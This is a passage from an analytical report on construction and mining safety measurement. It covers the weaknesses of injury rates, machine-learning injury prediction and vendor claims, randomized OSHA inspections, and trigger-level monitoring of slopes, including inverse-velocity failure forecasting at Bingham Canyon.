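The amount of data is also in doubt. The report gives 3.26 trillion worker-hours over 15 years (17 on its opening page), and the journal version, which has the same title, repeats the figure (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021). Over 15 years, that would require about 109 million full-time workers, or nearly 11 million at each company, which is impossible. "Trillion" is probably a mistake for "billion". In a later study by the same alliance, 29 companies logged 2.43 billion hours in seven years (Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues, 2025, *Annual Safety in Practice Report*).

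The slip doesn't affect the interval formula, but it matters for the finding about deaths. According to MSHA, the US mine safety regulator, American mining had 0.0101 deaths per 200,000 hours in fiscal 2025. At that rate, there would be about 165,000 deaths in 3.26 trillion hours and about 165 in 3.26 billion. Spread over ten companies and 180 months, 165 deaths could be enough to show a strong link with the injury rate but could easily be too few to show a weak one. The report doesn't say how strong a link the data can rule out.

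### Evidence from mines

Much larger sets of mining records do show a link between incidents and later deaths. Yorio and Moore (2018) tested the old theory that many minor incidents precede each serious one in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*. They examined whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death in the next, using federal records of 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. The records included 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year.

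Large mines have more incidents of every kind, including deaths, so Yorio and Moore allowed for hours worked and for the other types of incident. Before this adjustment, each permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death the following year by 6.6, and each near miss multiplied them by 1.08. Afterward, the multipliers were 1.37 and 1.02. Less serious injuries, which make up most of a recordable rate, no longer predicted deaths.

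In *Lagging or leading?* (2020), Yorio, Haas and colleagues repeated the analysis for 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, with 413 fatal events. They also allowed for hours worked but tested each type of incident separately. This time the less serious injuries did predict deaths, with the odds rising by 2% for each injury that led to lost working days and 4% for each injury that didn't. Near misses again predicted deaths, with a 3% increase in the odds for each one, but disabling injuries did not. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), which uses the same regulator's databases, also concludes, with significant caveats, that less serious incidents can predict deaths in the following year. The evidence for near misses is therefore fairly consistent, while the evidence for ordinary injuries depends on the years and the method.

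These effects are too small to be much help in judging any one mine. MSHA counted 28 deaths at 12,568 mines in fiscal 2025, so at most about 0.22% of mines had a death. If each extra injury raises the odds of a death by 4%, one extra injury raises that 0.22% chance to 0.23%, and ten raise it to about 0.33%. A difference like that could help a regulator choose which of 12,000 mines to inspect, but the manager of one mine would hardly notice it.

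Both sets of findings can be true, because a weak link may be detectable across 25,000 mines but not across ten companies. The mining studies also separate incidents by severity, while the recordable rate adds them together. A "near miss" in the mining records is often a serious event, since US mines must report unplanned roof falls, explosions and hoist failures even when nobody is hurt. A mine with several roof falls is, unsurprisingly, more likely to have a death.

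Yorio and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,000 serious incidents which found that minor incidents are informative about severe ones only within the same hazard category. Several minor falls from ladders may indicate a risk of a fatal fall, but not of a trench collapse. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, US investigators similarly concluded that recordable and lost-time injury rates do not effectively predict a plant's risk of catastrophe.

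Yorio and colleagues mention construction research in which efforts to push low injury numbers towards zero made deaths more likely. They also mention a comparison of US states in which those with low injury rates tended to have high death rates. One plausible explanation is that a firm can leave a sprained wrist out of its records much more easily than a death.

### Injuries missing from the records

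Cooper's *Take with a large pinch of salt* cites older British estimates that workers do not report 57% to 80% of incidents. These estimates come from comparing a labour survey with official injury reports. Employers also misclassify severity. In a 2015 HSE study, 25% of the injuries that employers had classed as less serious were major, and 10% of those classed as major were less serious.

Under-reporting distorts a trend very little if the share of injuries recorded stays constant. A firm that records half of its injuries every year will have an injury rate that is too low but still rises and falls with the true rate. The trend becomes misleading when the recorded share changes. If it rises from 50% to 65%, the rate goes up by 30% even if the same number of people are hurt. Models that predict injuries from these records can have the same problem, because they learn which sites report injuries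 as well as which sites are dangerous.

Bonuses are an obvious reason for the share of injuries that get recorded to change. Of the 72 companies that Oguz Erkal and colleagues surveyed, 24 tied pay to safety figures, and 21 of those used the recordable rate. Some of these companies said that workers became afraid to report injuries, and that managers worked to keep cases below the recordable threshold instead of learning from them. Because an injury that needs only first aid isn't recordable, a manager who would lose a bonus over one more recordable injury has a reason to argue that a cut needed only a dressing and not medical treatment.

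Oguz Erkal and colleagues also compared 13 companies that had stopped relying on the rate and turned to other measures with 16 that had not, before and after the change. At the companies that changed, the recorded rate rose by 0.35, or about 30%, from an earlier average of 1.16. The researchers suggest that people had started to report injuries they used to hide, but they make no causal claim. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, and the sites could also have become more dangerous.

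A second analysis in the same report gives a reason to check explanations of this kind before accepting them. Companies that adopted the Energy Wheel, a chart that helps crews spot hazards by their source of energy, had a 43% fall in their recorded rate. The report attributes this fall to better safety and the earlier rise to better reporting, and both explanations favour the alliance's own ideas. Data on injuries that are hard to hide, such as amputations and hospital admissions, would help to test these explanations. If those injuries stay level while minor injuries rise, better reporting is the more likely explanation.

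### Checking controls instead of counting injuries

Counting only deaths and life-altering injuries would remove most of the arguments about what is recordable, but these events are so rare that the rates would be much less reliable. At the mining death rate, a firm with 500 workers would average one death in about 20 years. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes looking at the work before anyone is hurt. An observer visits a crew, lists the hazards most likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and records whether each has an adequate safeguard. The score is the percentage of those hazards that have one.

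A hazard counts as high-energy if it involves more than 1,500 joules. Earlier research found that above this level, the most likely result of contact is serious injury or death. An 80 kg person falling two metres has slightly more energy than this, as does a 5 kg tool falling 31 metres. Observers rarely need to calculate the energy, because 13 icons for hazards such as suspended loads cover about 85% of the high-energy causes of serious injury in the literature.

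The safeguard, which the method calls a direct control, must pass three tests:

- It targets that particular hazard.
- It removes the energy or brings a person's exposure below 1,500 joules, provided that people have installed, checked and used it properly.
- It still works if someone makes a mistake during the job.

A machine guard or a properly anchored fall-arrest system can protect workers even when someone makes a mistake, whereas training, warning signs and reminders to "stay alert" depend on nobody making one.

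In the article's worked example, a crew uses lifting equipment to install a shelter over a pipe. The observer finds 15 hazards, nine of them high-energy. Five of those nine have direct controls (the power lines, for example, are switched off), so the score is 5/9, or 56%. The other four are the suspended load, its swing, the moving lifting machine and passing traffic. The only feasible control the observer found for these four was a solid barrier, which the crew didn't have. That finding is more useful than the 56%, because someone can put up a barrier the same day.

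The method also produces far more data than injuries do. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell estimate that a firm making 100 safety observations a month could collect over 1,000 assessments a year. If nine hazards sampled from a firm's work score 56%, the 95% range for the firm's score is 27% to 81%. With 1,000 hazards, the range is 53% to 59%. The real range would be wider because hazards on the same job tend to be controlled or neglected together, and wider still if observers mostly visit tidy sites.

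When Oguz Erkal and Hallowell published the method, they said that nobody had yet tested whether the score predicts deaths. They also advise against using the score to compare or reward teams, since a bonus for high scores would give observers a reason to overlook hazards. By 2025, 26% of the surveyed companies had adopted the assessments, but only 19% used them as a performance measure. Some avoided using the score so that nobody would turn it into a target.

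### Using a trend dashboard

A dashboard is most useful for deciding which reports to read and which sites to visit. Six hand injuries involving the same saw are worth investigating regardless of the overall injury rate. Sorting incidents by hazard and potential severity makes such patterns easier to find, and software can do much of the sorting. If the firm changes the software, it should also run the new version on old reports, because differences in how the two versions label incidents may be mistaken for a change in safety.

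Dashboards also need a rule for what counts as unusual. A division that averages five injuries a year will have ten or more in about 3% of years by chance alone. That is rare enough to justify a closer look at one division, but in a company with 20 such divisions, at least one will have ten or more injuries in nearly half of all years. A manager who demands an explanation each time will usually get one, even when the increase is due to chance.

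Near-miss reports need careful interpretation because an increase can be a good sign. In the mining data, reported near misses were 67% higher in the year after a death, and part of that increase may have come from people reporting incidents they used to ignore. A target to reduce near-miss reports would discourage reporting that the firm needs.

The injury rate is a poor basis for choosing between most contractors. If a client rejects any firm with a rate above 1.0, a contractor that worked 500,000 hours passes with two injuries (0.8) and fails with three (1.2). The contract could then depend on whether one cut needed stitches. The client would learn more by asking how each contractor controls the most dangerous tasks and then checking on site.

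A small or medium-sized firm has too few injuries for year-on-year changes to show whether a new safety programme worked. A comparison between firms that pay bonuses for low injury rates and firms that don't may mostly measure differences in reporting. Very large groups, such as whole industries over many years, have enough injuries to make chance a minor problem, but differences in reporting remain.

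A rise in incidents can reasonably prompt an extra inspection, because an unnecessary inspection does little harm. A low rate does not justify cancelling an inspection or removing a guard, because a site can go a year without a recordable injury while its crews work beside an unsupported trench.

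## Predicting which projects will have injuries

A single project's injury rate is mostly noise, but the contractor also knows how many people are on site, what work comes next, which hazards supervisors have reported and how long those hazards took to fix. Injury-prediction software combines this information into a score for each project, which safety managers use to decide where to send help. Oracle's Advisor for Safety, for example, makes weekly forecasts from safety observations, incident reports, payroll data and project schedules (Oracle, 2026).

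### From site records to a weekly ranking

The software first turns the records into a table, for example with one row for each project in each week. Payroll supplies the hours worked, and the schedule shows how far the job has progressed and what is due next. Observations and incident reports become counts, such as the number of hazards reported in the past month. These columns are the model's inputs, or features. A final column records whether anyone was injured in the following week, which is what the model predicts. Every feature must be something the contractor knew before that week began. Otherwise the model will look accurate in tests because it uses information that nobody will have when a prediction is needed.

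A Finnish master's thesis, Häkkä's *Application of Machine Learning to Predict Occurrence of Accidents* (2022), uses 16 features from more than 600 projects at one large contractor, including the number of previous accidents, near misses and management visits, the average time a site took to react to a hazard, and the share of the project completed. Some accident reports carried a cost code for a whole division, so nobody could tell which project they belonged to. Accident records from before 2019 were so incomplete that Häkkä left those years out.

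Observations are also hard to interpret. A site may report few hazards because it has few, or because nobody is looking for them. The contractor's safety experts had noticed that sites with active reporting tended to have fewer accidents, but that sites with a high share of positive comments sometimes had a higher risk.

The model then searches past rows for combinations of features that tended to come before injuries. Many of these models combine the results of several decision trees, each of which sorts the rows using simple questions, such as whether a site has had more than two accidents. Each week the model scores the current projects, the software ranks them by score, and managers send a safety adviser or an extra supervisor to the projects at the top. Oracle's product also suggests measures, such as closer supervision.

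The score may not be usable as a probability. Only about 1% of Häkkä's records were accidents, so she added artificial accident records to the training data until accidents made up half of it. This common method helps a model detect rare events, but it inflates the scores. When accidents are 1% of real cases, a score of 50% from a model trained this way corresponds to a probability of about 1%, and a score of 90% to about 8%. The order of the projects doesn't change, so a manager can still use the scores to rank them.

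### Three predictions that are easy to confuse

"Injury prediction" can mean predicting how severe an accident will be if it happens, whether one will happen, or whether an intervention would prevent it, and each of these needs different data.

| What the model predicts | Data it needs | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, if an accident happens | Accident reports | Which tasks need protection against serious harm |
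| Whether an accident will happen | Records of periods with and without accidents | Which projects to look at |
| Whether an intervention would prevent accidents | Similar projects with and without the intervention, ideally selected by lottery | Where to send help |

A model that predicts whether accidents happen can rank projects differently from one that predicts how severe they are. Suppose a crane job has a 1% chance of an accident next week, and 40% of its accidents are serious. An office fit-out has a 5% chance of an accident, and 4% of its accidents are serious. The severity model ranks the crane job first, while the other model ranks the fit-out first. Multiplying the two figures for each project gives a 0.4% chance of a serious accident on the crane job and 0.2% on the fit-out.

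A manager with one safety adviser still can't tell from the predicted risks where to send her. If the crane crew already has good controls, her visit might prevent only a tenth of its serious accidents, lowering the risk from 0.4% to 0.36%. If she could prevent half of those on the fit-out, the risk there would fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, and she should go to the fit-out.

### Severity once an accident has happened

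Most research has predicted the outcome of accidents because accident reports are the data firms have. *Application of machine learning to construction injury prediction* (Tixier and Hallowell, 2016) used 5,298 injury reports. Software searched each report for 80 attributes of the work that someone could have seen before the accident, such as a ladder, a slippery surface or welding. The models predicted the type of injury, the body part and the type of energy involved with skill scores between 0.24 and 0.44, where 0 is no better than guessing from overall frequencies and 1 is perfect. They had no skill at predicting severity.

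The same program had extracted the attributes and the outcomes from the same text, so the models might have been detecting quirks of the program. Baker, Hallowell and Tixier (2019), in *AI-based Prediction of Independent Construction Safety Outcomes from Universal Attributes*, removed this problem by using outcomes that safety staff had entered separately. With more than 90,000 reports from an oil and gas company, they could also predict severity, though they used only two levels, first aid and anything needing medical treatment or restricted work. They also found that several earlier studies had used outcomes such as "falling from roof" as inputs, which makes prediction easy but useless.

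*Safer Together* (2023) tested whether companies could make better predictions by pooling their data. Nine companies in construction, oil and gas, and electricity supply contributed records of 57,262 accidents. The pooled models beat the companies' own models in 41 of 50 combinations of company, sector and outcome. Their average gain was 4.4 points on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of real cases found. Pooling could therefore help small firms that have too few accidents to train a model.

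The 82% figure is weaker evidence for pooling than it seems, because it counts a win if any of several pooled versions beat the company's own model. There were ten pooled versions for each of 15 combinations of sector and outcome, and only 48 of those 150 had a higher average score across companies than the company-specific models. The pooled models had a harder task, though, since they usually had more categories to predict. For severity in construction, the best pooled version averaged 31.8 and the companies' own models averaged 35.3. The most serious category was an injury that caused lost time, so none of these models predicts deaths separately.

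Newer studies have mostly addressed the same question. Alsulamy, Alshayeb and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning applications for predicting safety incidents in construction industry*, predicted the type and severity of 203 incidents in Saudi Arabia, a very small sample for 14 explanatory variables. Ou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safer Sites*, assembled more than 50,000 US construction incidents and found that the language model GPT-4.1-mini classified severity correctly 83.5% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best older method. But the language model was given descriptions written after the accident, which may have revealed the outcome. Baker and colleagues had already warned that this tends to happen with models that use raw text.

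These models could help a supervisor plan a briefing, for example by showing that accidents involving a certain combination of tools and surfaces usually injure the hands. They can't predict which site will have an accident next week, because they were trained only on accidents. Few have reached a site. *A Review of Machine Learning for Analysing Accident Reports* (Shayboun, Kifokeris and Koch, 2025) found only six prototypes in the research it covered, and only four of those had been tried in a construction setting.

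### Whether an accident will happen

To predict whether an accident will happen, a model also needs examples of work that went well. For *Predicting Serious Injury and Fatality Exposure Using Machine Learning in Construction Projects* (2024), Oguz Erkal, Hallowell and colleagues collected data on both safe conditions and conditions that exposed workers to serious injury or death. A neural network was best at telling the two apart. The most influential factors included how long the crew had worked together, the supervisor's experience with that crew and how many workers the supervisor oversaw.

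This approach predicts dangerous conditions, so it doesn't depend on data about rare injuries, but a crew can work in those conditions for months without an accident. The factors that most influence its predictions aren't necessarily causes. Contractors may give their most established crews easier or harder work, and either would affect how much experience seems to matter. Still, a manager can act on a warning that a supervisor has too many workers, which makes it more useful than a high score with no explanation.

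Häkkä's thesis comes closer to predicting accidents themselves. Her models had to distinguish accident reports from ordinary site observations. For comparison, the table converts three models' results to the number of false alarms each would give in a set of records containing 100 accidents.

| Model | Accidents caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours (compares each case with the most similar past cases) | 76 | about 1,170 | 6% |
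| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 62 | about 110 | 35% |
| XGBoost (decision trees that correct each other's errors) | 44 | about 23 | 65% |

Häkkä preferred the first model because it missed the fewest accidents, and she considered a miss more costly than an unnecessary precaution. That makes sense if the precaution is a text message to the site manager. A safety department that can make 70 visits would do much better with XGBoost. (The thesis also gives the first model's share of correct warnings as 1.9%, but that is its figure for another model, and 6% fits the rest of the results.)

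It is doubtful that these results would hold up in a weekly ranking of projects. The cases without accidents were site observations rather than weeks without accidents, so the models may partly have learned how an accident record differs from an observation record. Häkkä also describes dividing the records into training and test sets but does not mention keeping each project's records together. If one record from a site was in the training set and another from the same site and week was in the test set, a model could do well by recognising the site. A fairer test would be to train the model on earlier years and use it to predict accidents at projects that were not in the training data.

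The number of previous accidents was the most important feature in all four models that could rank their features. This could mean that some sites are persistently dangerous, or that some sites are large. A site with 400 workers will normally have more past and future accidents than a site with 20, but the data did not include the number of workers or hours worked. Häkkä recommended that the contractor add this information.

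### Whether a visit would prevent injuries

The best evidence on the effect of sending help comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. OSHA used to list workplaces with high injury rates, and where a local office couldn't inspect them all, software selected some at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this random selection to compare similar workplaces, and found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, which makes inspections a very good investment.

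Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had made the same number of inspections at other workplaces on its lists. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with its actual programme |
|---|---|
| Past injuries, over four years | 1.9 times as many |
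| Injuries predicted by a machine-learning model | 2.1 times as many |
| Predicted benefit of an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

OSHA could therefore have achieved most of the improvement with a simple ranking based on four years of injury data, which requires only a spreadsheet. Its programme used injury rates from a single year, two years earlier, which are much noisier. Choosing inspections using a model's predictions of injuries would have prevented about 11% more injuries than the simple ranking, and choosing them by the predicted benefit of each inspection would have prevented about 16% more. These gains are worthwhile, but a regulator might reasonably prefer the simple ranking because it can explain the method to the firms it inspects.

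For OSHA, choosing workplaces to inspect by their predicted injuries worked almost as well as choosing them by the predicted benefit of an inspection. This is encouraging for contractors, who rarely have the data to predict the benefit of a visit. The two methods could in principle give very different results. As Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) write in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the workplaces with the worst records are not necessarily the ones where an inspection does the most good.

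However, the trial included almost no construction. Johnson and colleagues' online appendix shows that construction accounts for 4 of the 16,141 entries in the randomised sample, while manufacturing accounts for 57%. This follows from the design of the programme, which still covered only non-construction workplaces in 2025 (Claims Journal, 2025). A factory stays at the same address and does similar work for years, so an inspector's improvements can keep preventing injuries, and past injuries help predict future ones. Many construction projects would finish long before the end of the five-year follow-up.

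The evidence for construction itself is weaker. Ou and colleagues found that incidents were 17.3% less likely in the 90 days after an inspection prompted by a complaint than after other inspections. They matched the inspections on firm size, industry, region and past violations, but the inspections were not randomly assigned. They also compared two kinds of inspection, so the result doesn't measure how much an inspection helps compared with none. Visits from a contractor's own safety staff may well prevent injuries on construction sites, but the 9% figure does not estimate how many.

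### What the commercial claims mean

In an early test with the US contractor Suffolk, the image-analysis company Smartvid.io predicted about one in five safety incidents "with 81% accuracy", according to Construction Dive. "Accuracy" could again mean either the share of warnings that were right or the share of all cases, including those without incidents, that the model classified correctly. The table applies both meanings to 10,000 project-weeks, assuming that the model makes one prediction per project per week.

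| Meaning of "81% accuracy" | Weeks with an incident | Incidents caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of warnings are right | 100 | 20 | 5 | 81% |
| 81% of all weeks are classified correctly | 100 | 20 | 1,820 | 1% |
| 81% of all weeks are classified correctly | 2,000 | 400 | 300 | 57% |

If 81% of the warnings were right, the model was very good, although it missed four incidents in five. A contractor could act on every warning and would seldom waste a visit. If 81% of all weeks were classified correctly and incidents were rare, the model was almost worthless, because it would flag 18% of the weeks to catch 20% of the incidents, about the same as picking weeks at random. If incidents were more frequent, it would be useful, as the last row shows. A contractor could find out which case applies by asking the vendor how many warnings the model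 gave and how many were right.

Josh Kanner, who ran Smartvid.io at the time, is now a senior director at Oracle. Oracle trained Advisor for Safety on data equivalent to more than 10,000 years of projects, and says the product's forecasts help firms identify the 20% of projects that "could account for 80%" of their incidents. There are two ways to get the same 20% and 80% figures without any model, so they don't necessarily measure how well the model works.

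A simple way to predict which projects will have the most injuries is to rank them by hours worked, which requires only payroll records. Suppose a contractor has 10 projects with 400 workers each and 40 projects with 25 workers each. If every worker has the same risk of injury, the 10 large projects will have 80% of the injuries on average, because they have 80% of the workers. A buyer should therefore ask how the software compares with a ranking by hours. If the 20% of projects with the most hours have 70% of the incidents, and the 20% with the software's highest risk scores have 80%, the software has added ten percentage points. Oracle didn't publish that comparison with its launch announcement. Since its model uses payroll data, some of its accuracy presumably comes from hours worked.

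A claim that the top 20% of projects had most of the incidents is evidence of predictive ability only if someone saved the ranking before the incidents happened. If the projects are chosen afterwards, chance alone can produce the same result. For example, if many equally dangerous projects average 0.3 incidents each over some period, the 20% with the most incidents will have about 80% of the total by chance.

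Even a perfect ranking by expected injuries would send most visits to large projects. That is right if a visit prevents the same share of injuries everywhere, but one adviser can see much more of a 25-person site in a day than of a 400-person site. A firm could instead rank large and small projects separately, or allocate visits in proportion to the number of workers and use the model to find sites with an unusually high risk per hour worked.

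### A trial of the claimed reductions

Oracle also says that its customers' incident rates have fallen by "up to 50% or more" in the first year, and their spending on workers' compensation by as much as 75%. The phrase "up to 50% or more" sets no minimum or maximum, so it is compatible with almost any result. The sources are a 2020 industry report and customers' internal documents.

Before-and-after figures from customers are weak evidence that safety software reduces injuries, because firms may buy it after an unusually bad year. A firm that averages five injuries a year and buys the software after a year with nine will have 44% fewer injuries the next year, on average, even if nobody uses it. Firms may also hire safety staff or change how they record injuries when they buy the software.

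A contractor with many projects could run a trial by scoring them all and using a lottery to decide which of the high-scoring projects get the extra visits. A lottery is fair as long as there are too few advisers for every project, which was also why OSHA used one. The trial would show whether the visits prevent injuries, but not whether the software chooses projects better than a simple rule. To test that, half of the contractor's regions could send their visits to the projects with the highest scores, and the other half could send the same number to the projects with the most hours.

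If the software halves injuries, a trial wouldn't need to be very large to show it. At a rate of one recordable injury per 100 workers a year, a trial with about 5,000 workers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% reduction within a year. Detecting a 9% reduction like OSHA's would take about 185,000 workers in each group. Both figures are somewhat too low, because injuries on the same site are not independent. But several large contractors could run the smaller trial together, and a vendor confident of a 50% reduction would seem to have little reason to oppose it.

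The trial would also need an outcome that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report injuries. Hospital admissions are one option, but they are rare. Another is a high-energy control assessment by observers who don't know which sites had extra visits.

### When a warning prevents the accident

Once managers act on the scores, it is harder to tell whether the scores are right. Suppose a model flags 100 projects that each have a 20% chance of an accident in the next month, compared with 12% for other projects. Without extra help, 20 of the flagged projects would have an accident. Managers send extra supervisors, who prevent half of these accidents, so 90 flagged projects have none. The extra supervision prevented an accident in 10 of those 90, and the other 80 would have had none anyway. Nobody can tell which are which, so a vendor could count all 90 as successes while a sceptic counts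 them as false alarms.

Retraining the model on these records causes a bigger problem. The flagged projects now have an accident rate of 10%, compared with 12% elsewhere, so the new model will rate projects of this kind as safer than average and move them down the list. The supervisors will then go to other projects, and the accidents will return. Oracle offers to refine its predictions with each customer's own data. This could improve them, but after the first year the data will include the effects of Oracle's own warnings.

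Extra visits can also distort the data in the opposite direction. A safety adviser on site will record hazards and may persuade workers to report injuries they would otherwise have kept quiet about. The project then looks more dangerous, gets a higher score and receives more visits, while an unvisited site continues to look safe. Johnson and colleagues considered this possibility. When they excluded workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for poor injury record-keeping, the estimated effect of being selected for inspection rose slightly, from 3.5% to 4.0%, as one would expect if inspections had led some firms to report more.

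They also avoided most of the retraining problem by training their model of future injuries only on workplaces that the lottery had not selected for inspection, though about 28% of these were inspected within four years of the selection year. A contractor could do this on a small scale by visiting all the projects with the highest scores, then holding a lottery among those just below the cut-off, where it has enough advisers for only some. It could then see what happens on the projects that miss out. The lottery should only be used to allocate extra attention. A site has to fix a known hazard, such as an unsupported trench, whether or not the project is drawn.

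At a minimum, the contractor should record every visit, its date and what changed afterwards. The model can then distinguish between a project that had few accidents without intervention and one that had few after three weeks of extra supervision. It is also worth saving several months of scores without showing them to anyone before the system goes live, because that may be the last time the contractor can test the forecasts against accidents that the forecasts didn't influence.

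### Why score projects and not workers

If a model wrongly gives a project a high score, the project gets an unnecessary visit, but a worker wrongly given a high score may lose shifts or a job and never find out why. Software vendors could easily produce scores for individual workers from the same data. Häkkä notes that her contractor's accident records had no employee number linking an injured worker to other records, such as how often that person reported hazards. Adding that number would be enough to start ranking workers.

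Apart from the law on workers' data, the ranking would be mostly noise. At one recordable injury per 100 workers a year, about 49 of 1,000 equally careful workers will have at least one injury within five years by chance. Where the differences are real, they will often reflect the job, because erecting scaffolding is more dangerous than driving a delivery van. Workers would also soon learn that reporting an injury or a near miss raises their score, and they would stop making the reports the model depends on.

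Most of the useful information about people is available at the level of the crew or site. A project deserves extra attention if half the crew is new or if one supervisor is responsible for 40 workers. The remedy in both cases is to change the supervision, which doesn't require risk scores for individual workers.

A low score is a poor reason to take attention away from a project. If Oracle's figures are right, the bottom 80% of projects still have 20% of the incidents, and Häkkä's most precise model missed 56% of the accidents. A site can also get a low score because it reports very little. For this reason, OSHA selects some workplaces for inspection when their injury rates are markedly below the industry average.

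A safety department has a fixed number of advisers, so more visits to one project usually mean fewer to another. To limit the harm to projects that lose visits, the contractor can set a minimum number of inspections for every project, based on the work being done there, and use the scores only to allocate the remaining visits. It makes sense to send a few of those to low-scoring projects picked at random. Advisers may find a dangerous site that the model missed, and they will also collect data on sites the department would otherwise know only from their own reports.

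## Monitoring ground, structures and sites against trigger levels

Soil, rock and steel usually deform before they fail, and engineers can measure the deformation. They therefore have better data than a safety manager who ranks projects from hazard reports and hours worked. In a deep excavation, inclinometers measure how far the retaining walls have bent at each depth, and strain gauges measure the force in the struts, the steel beams that hold opposite walls apart. In an open-pit mine, radar scans the slopes and surveying instruments track prisms fixed to the rock.

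Readings prevent harm only if someone acts on them. The sensor produces a reading, an engineer or a program may project the readings forward, someone compares the result with a trigger level, and the crew takes the action agreed for that level. For a basement wall, the levels might be:

| Wall movement | Agreed action |
|---|---|
| Below 25 mm | Continue digging and read the instruments once a day |
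| 25 to 35 mm | Read them twice a day and have the designer look for the cause |
| Above 35 mm | Stop digging, clear the excavation and install extra props |

Mines call a table like this a trigger action response plan. Bakken, Chapin and Abrahams describe how Bingham Canyon, a copper mine in Utah, sets its trigger levels according to the expected type of failure, past experience, what the instruments can measure and how long the mine needs to respond.

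Early detection doesn't guarantee a good response. The mining supplier Orica examined five slope failures between 2016 and 2024 that killed people even though the mines had identified them early. In all five, the problem arose after the first detection. Orica chose the cases because people had died, so they don't show how often early detection fails to prevent deaths.

### The observational method

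Trigger levels also let engineers change a design during construction. This practice is called the observational method, and the American engineer Ralph Peck gave it its standard form in a 1969 lecture. A designer who must settle everything in advance has to assume poor ground throughout. With Peck's method, the designer works from the most probable conditions and also calculates what the instruments would read in the worst conditions consistent with the site investigation. Before work starts, the team decides what to measure and chooses an action for every foreseeable, significant departure from the expected readings.

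Suppose a basement would need four levels of props in the worst ground and three in the likely ground. The crew digs with three and monitors the wall, which can safely move 45 mm. If the wall might move 2 mm a day and the fourth level takes five days to install, it could move another 10 mm before the props are in, so the crew has to start installing them by the time it has moved 35 mm. This works if the props are already on site. If they take three weeks to arrive and install, the wall could move another 42 mm, and the trigger would have to be 3 mm. Saving the fourth level therefore depends as much on having its props ready as on the instruments.

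Peck ruled out the observational method for projects whose design cannot be changed during construction. The method also suits gradual failures much better than sudden ones, because a connection that snaps leaves no time for remedial work.

New Zealand's transport agency took what it called an "observational approach" to a road cutting, according to Pennington. It said engineers often do this where limited access and time restrict drilling and mapping. Workers had cut into the foot of the slope and were installing soil nails (steel bars that reinforce the ground) when it slipped. They noticed early signs and got clear, but watching the slope couldn't protect the road. A later report said that part of the slope was so close to failure that any disturbance was likely to move it. Peck's observational method also assumes that the team already knows the general nature of the ground, so it is a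 poor replacement for missing boreholes.

### Predicting when a slope will fail

A slope close to failure often moves faster and faster. Engineers can estimate the date of failure by plotting 1 divided by the speed, a method called inverse velocity. In this example, the slope speeds up over four days:

| Day | Speed (mm a day) | 1 ÷ speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 0.06 |
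| 3 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 4 (forecast) | 50 | 0.02 |
| 5 (forecast) | Failure | 0 |

The speeds form a steepening curve that is hard to extend by eye, but the last column falls by 0.02 a day in a straight line and reaches zero on day 5. The line is straight if the acceleration is proportional to the square of the speed:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = Av^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{1}{v} = A(t_f - t)$$

Here v is the speed, t is the time, t_f is the time of failure and A is a constant, which is 0.02 per millimetre in the example. The method assumes that the slope collapses at about the time when the formula gives an infinite speed, which no real slope reaches.

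The formula also helps to set a trigger. This slope passes 25 mm a day two days before failure and 50 mm a day one day before. If surveyors take one reading a day, the slope could pass 50 mm a day just after a reading, and the next reading would come as it collapsed. A trigger of 25 mm a day gives at least 24 hours' warning, which leaves 20 hours to spare if the evacuation takes four. With hourly radar readings, a trigger of 50 mm a day leaves about 19 hours to spare after the same evacuation. More frequent readings therefore allow a higher trigger, which will produce fewer false alarms.

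Small measurement errors can change the forecast substantially. If the instruments give 22 mm on day 3 instead of 25 mm, a line through the last two points moves the forecast from day 5 to just after day 6. A line fitted to all four points moves it only to about day 5.4, but it also responds more slowly when the slope really changes. Calculating the speed over very short periods makes the errors worse. If each position is uncertain by 1 mm, the difference between two positions is uncertain by about 1.4 mm. At 10 mm a day, that uncertainty is tolerable over a day, but it is more than three times the movement in an hour.

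The acceleration may also follow a different law. If it is proportional to the cube of the speed, the plot curves downward, and a straight line drawn along its latest part gives twice the time left, such as four days when only two remain. A plot that bends downward is therefore a reason to act sooner than the line suggests.

Some slopes accelerate after heavy rain and then slow down again, so the predicted date passes without a failure. A blast or an earthquake can bring a slope down before the date. Brittle materials may move too little before they break for the movement to be plotted.

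The method also needs readings from the part that is moving. AGU (2018), the American Geophysical Union's landslide blog, describes a collapse for which satellite radar showed the movement accelerating for about two months. Ground radar could measure only the benches in its line of sight. The researchers suggested that the operators could have used the satellite data to decide where to point the ground radar.

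### Bingham Canyon

The timing forecast worked at Bingham Canyon. Monitors detected instability on the north-eastern wall in November 2012, and the movement became more threatening early in 2013, according to the Utah Geological Survey's *Bingham Canyon’s Manefay Landslides and the Future of the Mine*. The mine's owner, Rio Tinto, stopped work in the area of concern, as Robotham, the company's chief geotechnical adviser, explains in *The Manefay Failure at Bingham Canyon Mine*. The mine also closed and removed a visitor centre that stood on the moving ground.

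On 10 April 2013 the speed reached about 2 inches (51 mm) a day. The mine evacuated all its employees at 11 a.m. and issued a press release at 2:38 p.m. warning of a slide. The first slide came at 9:30 p.m. and the second about an hour and a half later. Together they moved about 145 million tonnes of rock and mine waste, and nobody was hurt.

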